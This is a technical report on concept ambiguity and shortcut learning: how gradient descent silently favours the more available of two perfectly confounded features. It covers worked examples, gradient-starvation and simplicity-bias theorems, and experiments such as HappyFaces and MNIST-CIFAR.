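# Why standard training resolves concept ambiguity silently and with high confidence

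## Two concepts that fit the same training data

Concept ambiguity arises in machine learning when a set of labelled training examples fits two or more concepts equally well and those concepts disagree about some other input. A concept here is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs unlike any in training. The examples do not determine which rule a system should follow, but a system trained in the ordinary way will still follow one, usually without any sign that there was an alternative.

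The company Aligned AI built HappyFaces, a set of images that each show a face with a word written across it. In the labelled part of the set, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries the word SAD. A rule based only on the expression gets every labelled image right, and so does a rule based only on the text. Expression and text are therefore perfectly confounded in the training data.

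A smiling face marked SAD is a decoupled input, an input for which two confounded concepts give different labels. A person who had seen only the labelled images might well ask whoever made the labels whether they meant the face or the word. An ordinary image classifier can only output a probability for each of the two labels, so it can't ask. It will probably answer "sad", because networks tend to pick up the easier feature and a printed word is more prominent than a smile.

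Whether that answer is a mistake depends on the intended concept, the rule that the labellers had in mind. "Happy" is right if they wanted an emotion detector, and "sad" is right if they wanted something that reads text in images. Going by the face seems natural because we know what people usually want from photographs of faces, but the labelled images contain none of that knowledge. The HappyFaces challenge therefore requires two classifiers, one per concept, and provides extra unlabelled images with all four combinations of expression and word. A lone text-reader does badly at this task because, on a test set with equal numbers of the four combinations, it gets the word right every time but the expression right exactly half the time.

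Sometimes the labellers have not decided which concept they mean. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People could once define death as a stopped heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Once doctors could revive patients whose hearts had stopped, people had to decide for the first time which of these things they had cared about.

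### The tank classifier

The best-known illustration of the problem is much older than HappyFaces, and it probably never happened. In a version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army photographs a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks partly hidden behind the trees, and trains a neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network correctly sorts held-out pictures from both sets, but it fails completely on new pictures taken later in the same wood. The army had photographed the wood with tanks on a sunny day and without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

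*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many tellings of the story, traces them back and finds no primary source. The tellings disagree on nearly every detail, including whose tanks they were, whether some were plywood, and whether the telltale sign was cloud, shadow, time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a question from an audience. Computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had stood up at a talk on detecting tanks in pictures and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed his suggestion. He may well have been wrong, because the research he most likely heard about used a filter that removes overall brightness.

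The essay also argues that a modern image network probably wouldn't fail in this way under a normal workflow, because developers routinely brighten and darken their training pictures at random and usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman nonetheless produced the failure by fine-tuning CLIP, a large pretrained image model, on images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly, but it didn't reliably separate similar images with a weaker bias. In a random sample of thirty of these, most of the half it rated more tank-like had no tank. Leask and colleagues chose their images to produce this outcome and give no accuracy figures, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the failure happens by accident.

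Two concepts can also fit the same training data by accident. Franklin and colleagues cite a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, which are used to treat it. The classifier was therefore good at identifying patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. A smaller case comes from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once photographed different types of bugs on microscope slides made on different days. A classifier learned to use the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell the bugs apart with remarkable accuracy.

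### Inductive ambiguity identification

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the general problem for systems that learn human values from examples in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* in 2014. Suppose a training set labels many observations of happy humans as good and many of suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a system following it might build cheap animatronic figures that smile. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method that takes a training set and a model of the world, finds the dimensions along which the training set gives no information, and queries the operators about them.

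Two years later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues took up the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted to train systems to detect when the training data leave the classification of a new input "highly under-determined", and to tell their users. They illustrate this with the tank story, retold with Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. They expect a classifier to find a very simple boundary such as brightness, but they also want it to recognise that the data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask about them.

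Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set. For example, one rule agrees with the expression rule on every labelled face but gives the opposite answer for anyone wearing a green hat. If every such rule counted, every new input would be ambiguous and a system would never stop asking questions. Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, avoids this by counting only simple concepts. It says an inductive ambiguity exists when more than one simple concept fits the data, even if one is much simpler than the others. That last condition matters because the user may have meant "camouflaged tank" even though brightness is a far simpler concept. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty in terms of which questions are worth asking. It matters a great deal whether the human-shaped things are actually humans, and hardly at all whether there is a breeze, so a useful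 system would have to distinguish these questions before asking the user.

Some learning methods are designed to report ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues describe one called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible given the data, and it classifies an input only if all of them give the same label. Otherwise it outputs a symbol that means "don't know", and a human supplies the label. If one hypothesis concerns tank type and another concerns brightness, the learner outputs this symbol for a bright picture of an American tank. However, efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear rules in a few dimensions, and the guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Neural networks are far more complex than these families. Taylor and colleagues had some hope for Bayesian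 classifiers, which spread probability over many hypotheses, but they observed that ordinary neural networks do not identify ambiguities by default and are notoriously overconfident.

### What a classifier computes

A feature is any property of an input that a model can extract and use, such as the brightness of a photograph or the word written across it. A feature that predicts the label in training but is not the intended concept is a shortcut. In a two-class problem, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the model turns its features into a single raw score $z$, the logit. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the probability of label $+1$ is

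$$p(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A logit of 0 means that the label $+1$ has a probability of 50%, a logit of 2.2 means about 90%, and a logit of 4.6 means about 99%. Negative logits favour the label $-1$ in the same way. The sign of the logit therefore gives the predicted label, and its size gives the confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to that label.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine the logit, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs match the labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For an example with label $y$, it equals $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$. The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, about 0.01 at 99%, and about 4.6 at 1%. Gradient descent computes how the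 average loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The average covers only the training examples, so it does not depend on the model's output for a smiling face marked SAD.

A new input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Developers normally hold back part of their data from training and test the model on it, which is an in-distribution test. The network in the tank story passes this test because the held-back pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures.

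Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is later used on. Research on shortcuts often studies a milder shift than the one in HappyFaces. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, the intended feature predicts the training label perfectly and the shortcut predicts it imperfectly. A learner can then use the training examples that contradict the shortcut to avoid relying on it, but under perfect confounding there are no such examples.

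### Ambiguity and novelty

Concept ambiguity is easy to confuse with novelty, which means being unlike the training inputs. Taylor and colleagues describe their problem as very close to "robustness to distributional change", a research topic that includes detecting novel inputs and handling them cautiously. But a smiling face marked HAPPY, photographed underwater in green light, is novel without being ambiguous, since the expression rule and the text rule both return "happy". A smiling face marked SAD is ambiguous but only mildly novel, because smiles and the word SAD are both common in the training set and only their combination is new. A novelty detector might flag both images or only the underwater one, but either way it would not identify the two concepts in dispute. A human label for the underwater photograph helps with underwater photographs, while a label for the smiling face marked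 SAD helps settle what all the earlier labels meant.

### An example with two features

A very small data set is enough to reproduce the situation in numbers. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each input have a strong feature $x_1 = 2y$ and a weak feature $x_2 = y$. There is no noise, so only two different training inputs exist:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label in training | Sign of $x_1$ | Sign of $x_2$ |
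|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $(-2, -1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $(2, -1)$ | absent | $+1$ | $-1$ |

The rules "the label is the sign of $x_1$" and "the label is the sign of $x_2$" both fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree on the decoupled input $(2, -1)$. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because a million further examples would be copies of the same two points. In HappyFaces, $x_1$ corresponds to the text and $x_2$ to the expression, so $(2, -1)$ corresponds to an unsmiling face marked HAPPY.

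The larger scale of $x_1$ represents availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. Availability is separate from how well a feature predicts the label, which here is the same for both features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) similarly generates artificial data from two hidden features and multiplies each by a factor called amplification, which covers both making a feature larger and repeating it. For images, the paper varies the number of pixels a feature occupies. It also treats a feature as less available when a network must undo several nonlinear transformations to recover it, which the two-number example leaves out.

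The simplest model for these data has one weight for each feature and computes the logit $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. With weights $(2, 0)$ it uses only the strong feature, and with weights $(0, 4)$ only the weak one. Both give a logit of 4 on $(2, 1)$ and $-4$ on $(-2, -1)$, so the training loss is identical and the confidence on every training example is about 98%. On $(2, -1)$, weights $(2, 0)$ give a logit of 4 and weights $(0, 4)$ give $-4$.

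## How gradient descent comes to use one feature and neglect the other

Gradient descent favours the more available feature because changing that feature's weight lowers the loss faster. All the weights share one loss, so once the favoured feature has brought the loss close to zero, little gradient is left for any other feature. The example with a strong feature $x_1 = 2y$ and a weak feature $x_2 = y$ is small enough to work through by hand.

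### One layer of weights

Take the linear model $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and start both weights at zero. Both training inputs give the same value of $yz$, which is $m = 2w_1 + w_2$. This quantity, the margin, is the logit counted in favour of the correct label, and the average loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2p, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

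Here $p$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Each rate is the size of the feature multiplied by $p$. Since $p$ is the same for both weights, $w_1$ always grows twice as fast as $w_2$, and the weights stay in the ratio 2:1 throughout training.

A confidence of 99.9% requires a margin of $\ln 999 \approx 6.91$, which the model reaches at $w_1 \approx 2.76$ and $w_2 \approx 1.38$. The strong feature then contributes 5.53 to the logit and the weak one 1.38. The ratio is 4:1 because the scale of $x_1$ affects both the gradient and the output.

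That preference is fairly mild, but $w_2$ still ends up much smaller than it would without $x_1$. If $x_1$ were missing from the data, $w_2$ would have to reach 6.91 to produce the same confidence. With $x_1$ present it reaches only 1.38, and if $x_1$ were $4y$ instead of $2y$ it would reach only 0.41. The weights never stop growing, because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but at 99.9% confidence both gradients are 500 times smaller than at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Learning one feature removes most of the error that would have trained the network to use the other.

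### Two layers of weights

Now give each feature two weights in series. If the two start out equal they stay equal, so one letter will do for both, and the model is

$$f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2.$$

It can represent the same functions as before, as long as the effective weights $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$ are not negative. What changes is the path that training takes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 4 u_1 p, \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 2 u_2 p.$$

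Each weight now appears in its own rate of growth, so a weight grows in proportion to its current size, like money at compound interest. The strong feature earns twice the rate of interest. Whenever $u_2$ doubles, $u_1$ quadruples. If both start at 0.01, the effective weights start at $w_0 = 0.0001$ and obey

$$\frac{w_1}{w_0} = \left(\frac{w_2}{w_0}\right)^2$$

throughout training. At 99.9% confidence $2w_1 + w_2 = 6.91$, and substituting $w_1 = 10{,}000\,w_2^2$ gives $w_2 \approx 0.019$ and $w_1 \approx 3.44$. The ratio is close to 186:1, and the strong feature supplies 99.7% of the logit.

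| Effective weight $w_1$ | Effective weight $w_2$ | Ratio | Confidence in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1:1 | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10:1 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100:1 | 88% |
| 3.44 | 0.019 | 186:1 | 99.9% |

Most of the imbalance builds up while the model is still close to guessing. When the ratio reaches 10:1, the confidence has moved by only half a percentage point and the loss has barely changed. The strong feature then removes the error before the weak weight, which grows by a factor of only 186, can move far from its starting point.

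The weak feature is not hard to learn. Trained on $x_2$ alone, the same two-layer model reaches 99.9% confidence in about twice the time it needs with $x_1$ alone. Longer training on both features doesn't let $x_2$ catch up, because the relation between the weights still holds. At 99.9999% confidence, the ratio is about 263:1.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derive a more general growth law for a network with $N$ layers. In the notation used here, an effective weight $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $p\,w^{2-2/N}$. With one layer the exponent is 0, so a weight's size doesn't affect its growth and the two weights keep a fixed proportion. With two layers the exponent is 1, which is compound growth. With three layers it is 4/3, and a lead widens even faster. A three-layer version of the example, started from the same effective weights of 0.0001, ends at a ratio of about 4,700:1. Larger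 starting weights reduce the imbalance. If the two-layer model starts with $u = 0.1$ instead of 0.01, the weights compound less before the error nears zero, and the ratio ends at only 18:1.

Near-exclusive use of one feature requires some separation between the features' paths as well as depth. The model above gives each feature its own path. If both features instead fed the same hidden units of a linear network, each unit's two incoming weights would again receive gradients in the ratio 2:1. If the weights started small, the network's overall weights on the two features would then end near 2:1, however many layers it had. A real network may well have some separation when two features require different computations, as reading a word and recognising a smile presumably do, but the example assumes it.

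Any loss that depends only on the margin $m$ multiplies both gradients by the same factor, so switching between such losses can change where the weights stop but not the path they follow. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, falls to exactly zero at a margin of 1, and with it the two-layer model stops at a ratio of about 70:1.

### Starvation in a nonlinear network

The theorem with which Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced gradient starvation concerns frequency instead of scale. Suppose every example of one class contains a first feature, only a fraction $q$ of them contain a second, and neither feature ever occurs in the other class. Train a network with one hidden layer until it gives every example of the class a confidence of at least $1-\delta$. Under some conditions on the initial weights, an input that contains only the second feature then receives a probability of at most

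$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-q \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the bound is 72%, although the second feature is perfectly reliable evidence for the class. The proof compares growth rates much as above. The network can learn the second feature only from examples that contain both features, and the error on those examples shrinks as it learns the first. But when $q = 1$ the bound is $1-\delta$, so the theorem predicts no starvation for two features that always occur together. The theorem also assumes that inputs from different classes activate different hidden units from the start.

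Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained a standard deep network on them. The network classified altered test images perfectly but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is no better than guessing. Brightness always matched the animal's shape in training, and the network had evidently relied on brightness. The researchers attribute this to starvation, arguing that brightness is present in every picture while details such as whiskers are much rarer. The test scores are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others.

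*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner demonstration, using a network with 500 hidden units trained on points in a plane that form two interlocking classes. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes by horizontal position, the network ignored the vertical axis and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary. The vertical axis still carried about as much information as before, and the shift had only made it possible to reach a negligible loss without it.

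Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows or by learning chess. They argue that the harm comes from failing to learn chess, which the book contains everything needed to teach, rather than from learning the arrows. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is still reliable on new data, because ignoring the weaker features protects a network from overfitting.

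### A straight boundary against a slab

In the running example the features differ in size. They can also differ in the shape of the boundary they need, and this is the usual setting for research on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the feature or function that is simplest for them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a classifier needs in order to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Their theorem compares two coordinates that both determine the label:

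- The linear coordinate is $-1$ for one class and $1$ for the other, so a single threshold separates them.
- The 3-slab coordinate is $0$ for one class and either $-1$ or $1$ for the other, so a classifier has to cut on both sides of zero.

The other $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit's outgoing weight is set randomly to $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and stays fixed. Only the incoming weights are trained. They start as small Gaussian random numbers and are updated by mini-batch gradient descent on the hinge loss. The number of examples is between $cd^2$ and $d^{\alpha}/c$, for a constant $c$ and some $\alpha > 2$, and $d$ must be large compared with $\sqrt{k}\log k$.

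Theorem 1 states that after a number of steps that does not grow with $d$, and with probability close to 1, the network's test error is at most $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ and every hidden unit $j$ satisfies

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right),$$

where $w_{1j}$ is its weight on the linear coordinate and $w_{2j}$ its weight on the slab. The linear weight is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, and the slab weight has hardly moved from its initial value.

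The first gradient step largely explains this. If the values $-1$ and $1$ are equally common, the slab coordinate is uncorrelated with the label. In a hidden unit that has not yet specialised, the examples therefore push the slab weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, while they all push the linear weight in the same direction. To use the slab, different units would have to specialise in its two sides, and the linear coordinate removes most of the error before they do.

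Shah and colleagues show that the same happens with many hidden units, so the cause isn't a lack of capacity. Their theorem covers a network with one frozen layer, trained on artificial data, and describes an early moment in training, so it doesn't rule out that the slab weights would grow later. They support the theorem with experiments on other architectures and on images.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) examine what happens later. They object that Shah's data set is a very special case and that the formal conditions in *Gradient Starvation* are hard to interpret. Their result covers any data in which the coordinates are independent given the label and exactly one coordinate, the linear one, separates the classes by a threshold with a margin of at least 1. There may be arbitrarily many other coordinates, and they may still determine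 the label in a nonlinear way. The network is infinitely wide, and both layers are trained with cross-entropy loss. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network converges to a function of the linear coordinate alone.

This describes the end of training, so it complements Shah's theorem, but it assumes convergence and again covers only a single hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues say they know of no comparable description for deeper networks. They tested the idea on real photographs by training a network with one hidden layer on features from a large pretrained image model. On a two-class subset of ImageNet, they found a single direction in the feature space that nearly determined the predictions. When they kept an image's position along that direction and took everything else from another image, accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%. A second network trained without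 that direction also did well, so the first had left usable information unused.

### A linear shortcut against XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes ordinary training of both layers of a network from start to finish and shows starvation mathematically. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, each $-1$ or $1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries: it is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they agree. Neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining entries are random. The examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label form the minority group, and they are decoupled inputs in this report's sense. Perfect confounding is the limit $\lambda = 0$.

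The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and it sees a fresh batch of examples at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$, training passes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** lasts about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps, a tiny part of the whole. In each hidden unit, the incoming weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight, so that the two reinforce each other.
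- **Phase Ib** lasts about $\log\log d\,/\eta$ steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially, and by the end the sign of the shortcut determines nearly every prediction. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but the additive push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is now confident on the majority group, so the growth of the shortcut slows down. Each update to the XOR weights carries a factor of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut has built up, and they stay close to their initial size.

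The exponential factor in Phase II has the same role as $p$ in the running example. The shortcut takes the lead because it grows faster at the start, and the factor preserves that lead throughout the period the theorem covers.

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, and suitable learning rate, width, batch size and initial scale. Under these conditions, after roughly as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group, for some constant $C$ and with high probability. Minority-group accuracy therefore tends to 0 as $d$ grows, which means the network follows the shortcut on practically all decoupled inputs.

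Weaker correlations turn out quite differently. If $\lambda$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the shortcut weights stop growing once the confidence they produce reaches $1-\lambda$. With one counterexample in ten, for instance, confidence beyond 90% costs more on the counterexamples than it gains on everything else. Some error therefore remains for the XOR weights to learn from. In a simplified model with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

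$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.014 for $\lambda = 0.001$, and it falls to zero as the counterexamples disappear. Simulations with $d = 100$ agree in outline. When $\lambda$ is large enough, some units learn XOR after a few hundred steps while others keep the shortcut, so the two features end up on separate paths through the network.

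There is still no full proof for constant $\lambda$. The theorem for extreme correlations is better established, but it covers only small networks trained on artificial binary data, up to a certain number of steps. The restriction to extreme correlations matters little for perfectly confounded concepts, because their correlation is as strong as possible.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions of a kernel

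The theorems so far compare particular pairs of features. A more general account uses the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how far a small training step on one of them changes the network's output on the other. Formally, it is the inner product of two gradients,

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. In an extremely wide network with suitable initial weights, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model, and its training breaks up into independent parts.

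Those parts are the eigenvectors of the kernel's matrix on the training set. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and its eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns that pattern. With a squared-error loss, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\kappa$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\kappa t}$, so the network learns a pattern ten times as fast if its eigenvalue is ten times as large. Eigenfunctions extend the idea from a training set to a whole distribution of inputs.

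*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that shortcuts are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and proves this for a linear network whose inputs fall into Gaussian clusters. In this setting, a feature becomes a shortcut when most examples belong to clusters in which it matches the label and a few belong to clusters in which it doesn't. Directions that point towards heavily populated clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

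Speed alone wouldn't matter if the other directions caught up in the end. Lim and colleagues therefore also compute the network after training with squared error has converged. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take centres of length 1 and shares of 95% and 5%. With a variance of 0.1 the weights are about 0.90 and 0.33, but with a variance of 0.001 they are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. So the preference for the large cluster survives training only if the examples within a cluster are spread out.

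Researchers disagree about the cause and the remedy. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the neglect of features to the way cross-entropy couples the learning of different features, and they propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, called spectral decoupling. On coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test, this raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%, apparently because the network learned shape as well as colour. However, they used the test environment to tune the penalty. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, the proportions between a linear network's weights approach those of a network trained with squared error, which still favours the shortcut. Similarly, in the running example, a penalty on the logit depends only on the margin, so it can stop the weights earlier on their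 path but cannot change that path.

Lim and colleagues also measured how closely different labellings align with the top eigenvectors of the kernel in a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network. On photographs of birds and celebrity faces, the shortcut labelling aligned better than the true one. They chose the shortcut labellings by inspecting the network's predictions, so its agreement with them on test images is expected, but the alignment with the kernel is a separate finding. The mathematical part of the account covers only linear networks, which excludes ResNet-18, and the claim about speed also assumes infinite width.

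Perfect confounding poses a more basic difficulty for accounts of this kind. On the two training inputs of the running example, the linear model's kernel has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding function is proportional to $2x_1 + x_2$. The kernel account therefore treats the two features as one, and the preference for $x_1$ appears only in its larger coefficient. *Gradient Starvation* has a similar gap. It uses the same linearised setting and says a feature is starved when strengthening another feature lowers the trained network's response to it. But its theorem proves this for two features that each belong almost entirely to their own block of examples, whereas under perfect confounding every example contains both.

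In linear regression, a small departure from perfect confounding can change which features the model uses. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) considers labels that depend only on a core feature, which is correlated with a spurious one. Without regularisation, and with enough data, the fitted model on average doesn't use the spurious feature, however simple that feature is. Penalising large weights brings the reliance back, and the penalty that gives the best in-distribution test loss lies in a range where reliance still increases with the penalty. The result for the unpenalised model requires that the data determine a unique best set of weights. In the running example they don't, because every pair of weights with the same value of $2w_1 + w_2$ gives the same loss, and only the path of gradient descent determines which pair the model ends up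 with.

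## Experiments in which both features predict the label perfectly

The theorems above describe small or idealised networks, and standard networks may behave differently. To find out, researchers have trained standard networks on data in which two or more features predict the label equally well. They then test each network on inputs where those features predict different labels and see which feature its answers follow. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023.

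### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah and colleagues, who proved the theorem about a linear and a slab coordinate, also ran many experiments on the same kind of data. Their linear coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. A $k$-slab coordinate has $k$ bands that alternate between the two classes, so a classifier needs $k-1$ linear pieces to separate them, which means four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab.

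The dataset LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs, and MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs. In both datasets, any single coordinate determines the label. A third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph into one image. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck.

Shah and colleagues test which features a trained network uses by randomising some of them. They take a test example, keep its label and simple feature, and replace all its complex features with those of another example chosen at random. Because the two classes are equally common, the new complex features all match the wrong label about half the time. If the network relies on them, its performance should drop. The reverse test replaces the simple feature and keeps the complex ones.

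Shah and colleagues measure performance mainly by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how well the logits rank examples of one class above those of the other. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a random one gives about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature randomised | AUC, complex features randomised |
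|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | one linear coordinate | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the third covers four standard image networks. In every case the network's predictions followed the simple feature, even when all the complex features contradicted it. The same happened when Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one simple feature and 249 complex ones.

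AUC depends only on the ranking, so a network could score 1.0 and still make some use of the complex features. In the running example at 99.9% training confidence, reversing the weak feature lowers the one-layer model's logit from 6.91 to 4.14, but the two-layer model's only to 6.87. Neither model changes its prediction, so accuracy doesn't capture this difference. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the logits too, and found that randomising all the complex features left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged. The networks in these experiments behaved much more like the two-layer model.

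The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the artificial data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. Changing the optimiser, activation function, dropout rate or weight decay made no difference, and scaling the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 made none either. Larger initial weights did reduce the imbalance in the running example, but AUC is probably too coarse to show a change of that kind.

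A separate test used a single small change, added to every input and chosen to flip as many predictions as possible. On LMS-5, 99.6% of this change fell on the linear coordinate, and on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% fell on the digit. Training the MNIST-CIFAR networks to withstand such changes made them more robust, but they still did not use the photograph.

### Digits joined to photographs

The photograph in MNIST-CIFAR predicts the label well on its own. GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the photographs alone. The digit allows practically 100%, so some preference for it is reasonable, but that small gap can't explain why the networks made no measurable use of the photograph. The result also held for two other pairings of digits and photographs.

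Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed this design so that the digit only narrows down the answer. The label is now what the photograph shows, and each digit is paired with two kinds of photograph. For example, the digit 1 appears in training only with automobiles and cats, so the network has to use the photograph to distinguish between them.

Du then tested the network on all combinations of digit and photograph. When a picture of a dog came with the digit 1, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. Overall, it identified the right type in only 49% of cases but distinguished animals from vehicles in 97%. It evidently used the photograph to choose among the labels consistent with the digit, and followed the digit when the two conflicted. A network can therefore learn a complex feature to the extent that a simple one leaves errors to correct, so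 Shah's result doesn't mean that a simple feature always prevents a network from learning a complex one.

Du also retrained only the last layer of the network on images without the misleading pairing. Accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The layers below were probably missing some of the information needed to tell cats from dogs. If they had fully represented the difference and the last layer had just given it no weight, retraining that layer should have closed more of the gap.

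### A less reliable feature can still win

Shah and colleagues also made the linear coordinate slightly unreliable. In a tenth of the examples, it took a value between −0.1 and 0.1 that was unrelated to the class, so this coordinate alone allowed at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs, and each still determined the label perfectly. Fully connected networks trained on these data reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. Randomising the linear coordinate lowered this to about 50%, so the networks were relying on the simpler feature, even though this made them roughly five points less accurate than the slabs allowed.

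Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and allowed up to ten million updates, so a poor choice of settings probably doesn't explain the result. The result seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, in which a network eventually overcomes a shortcut that fails in a constant fraction of cases. One difference is that their network sees fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise the exceptions. Shah's networks got 98% to 99.9% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of the exceptions. But memorisation isn't the whole explanation, because when stronger weight decay prevented it, the networks still stayed at 95% accuracy on both training and test data.

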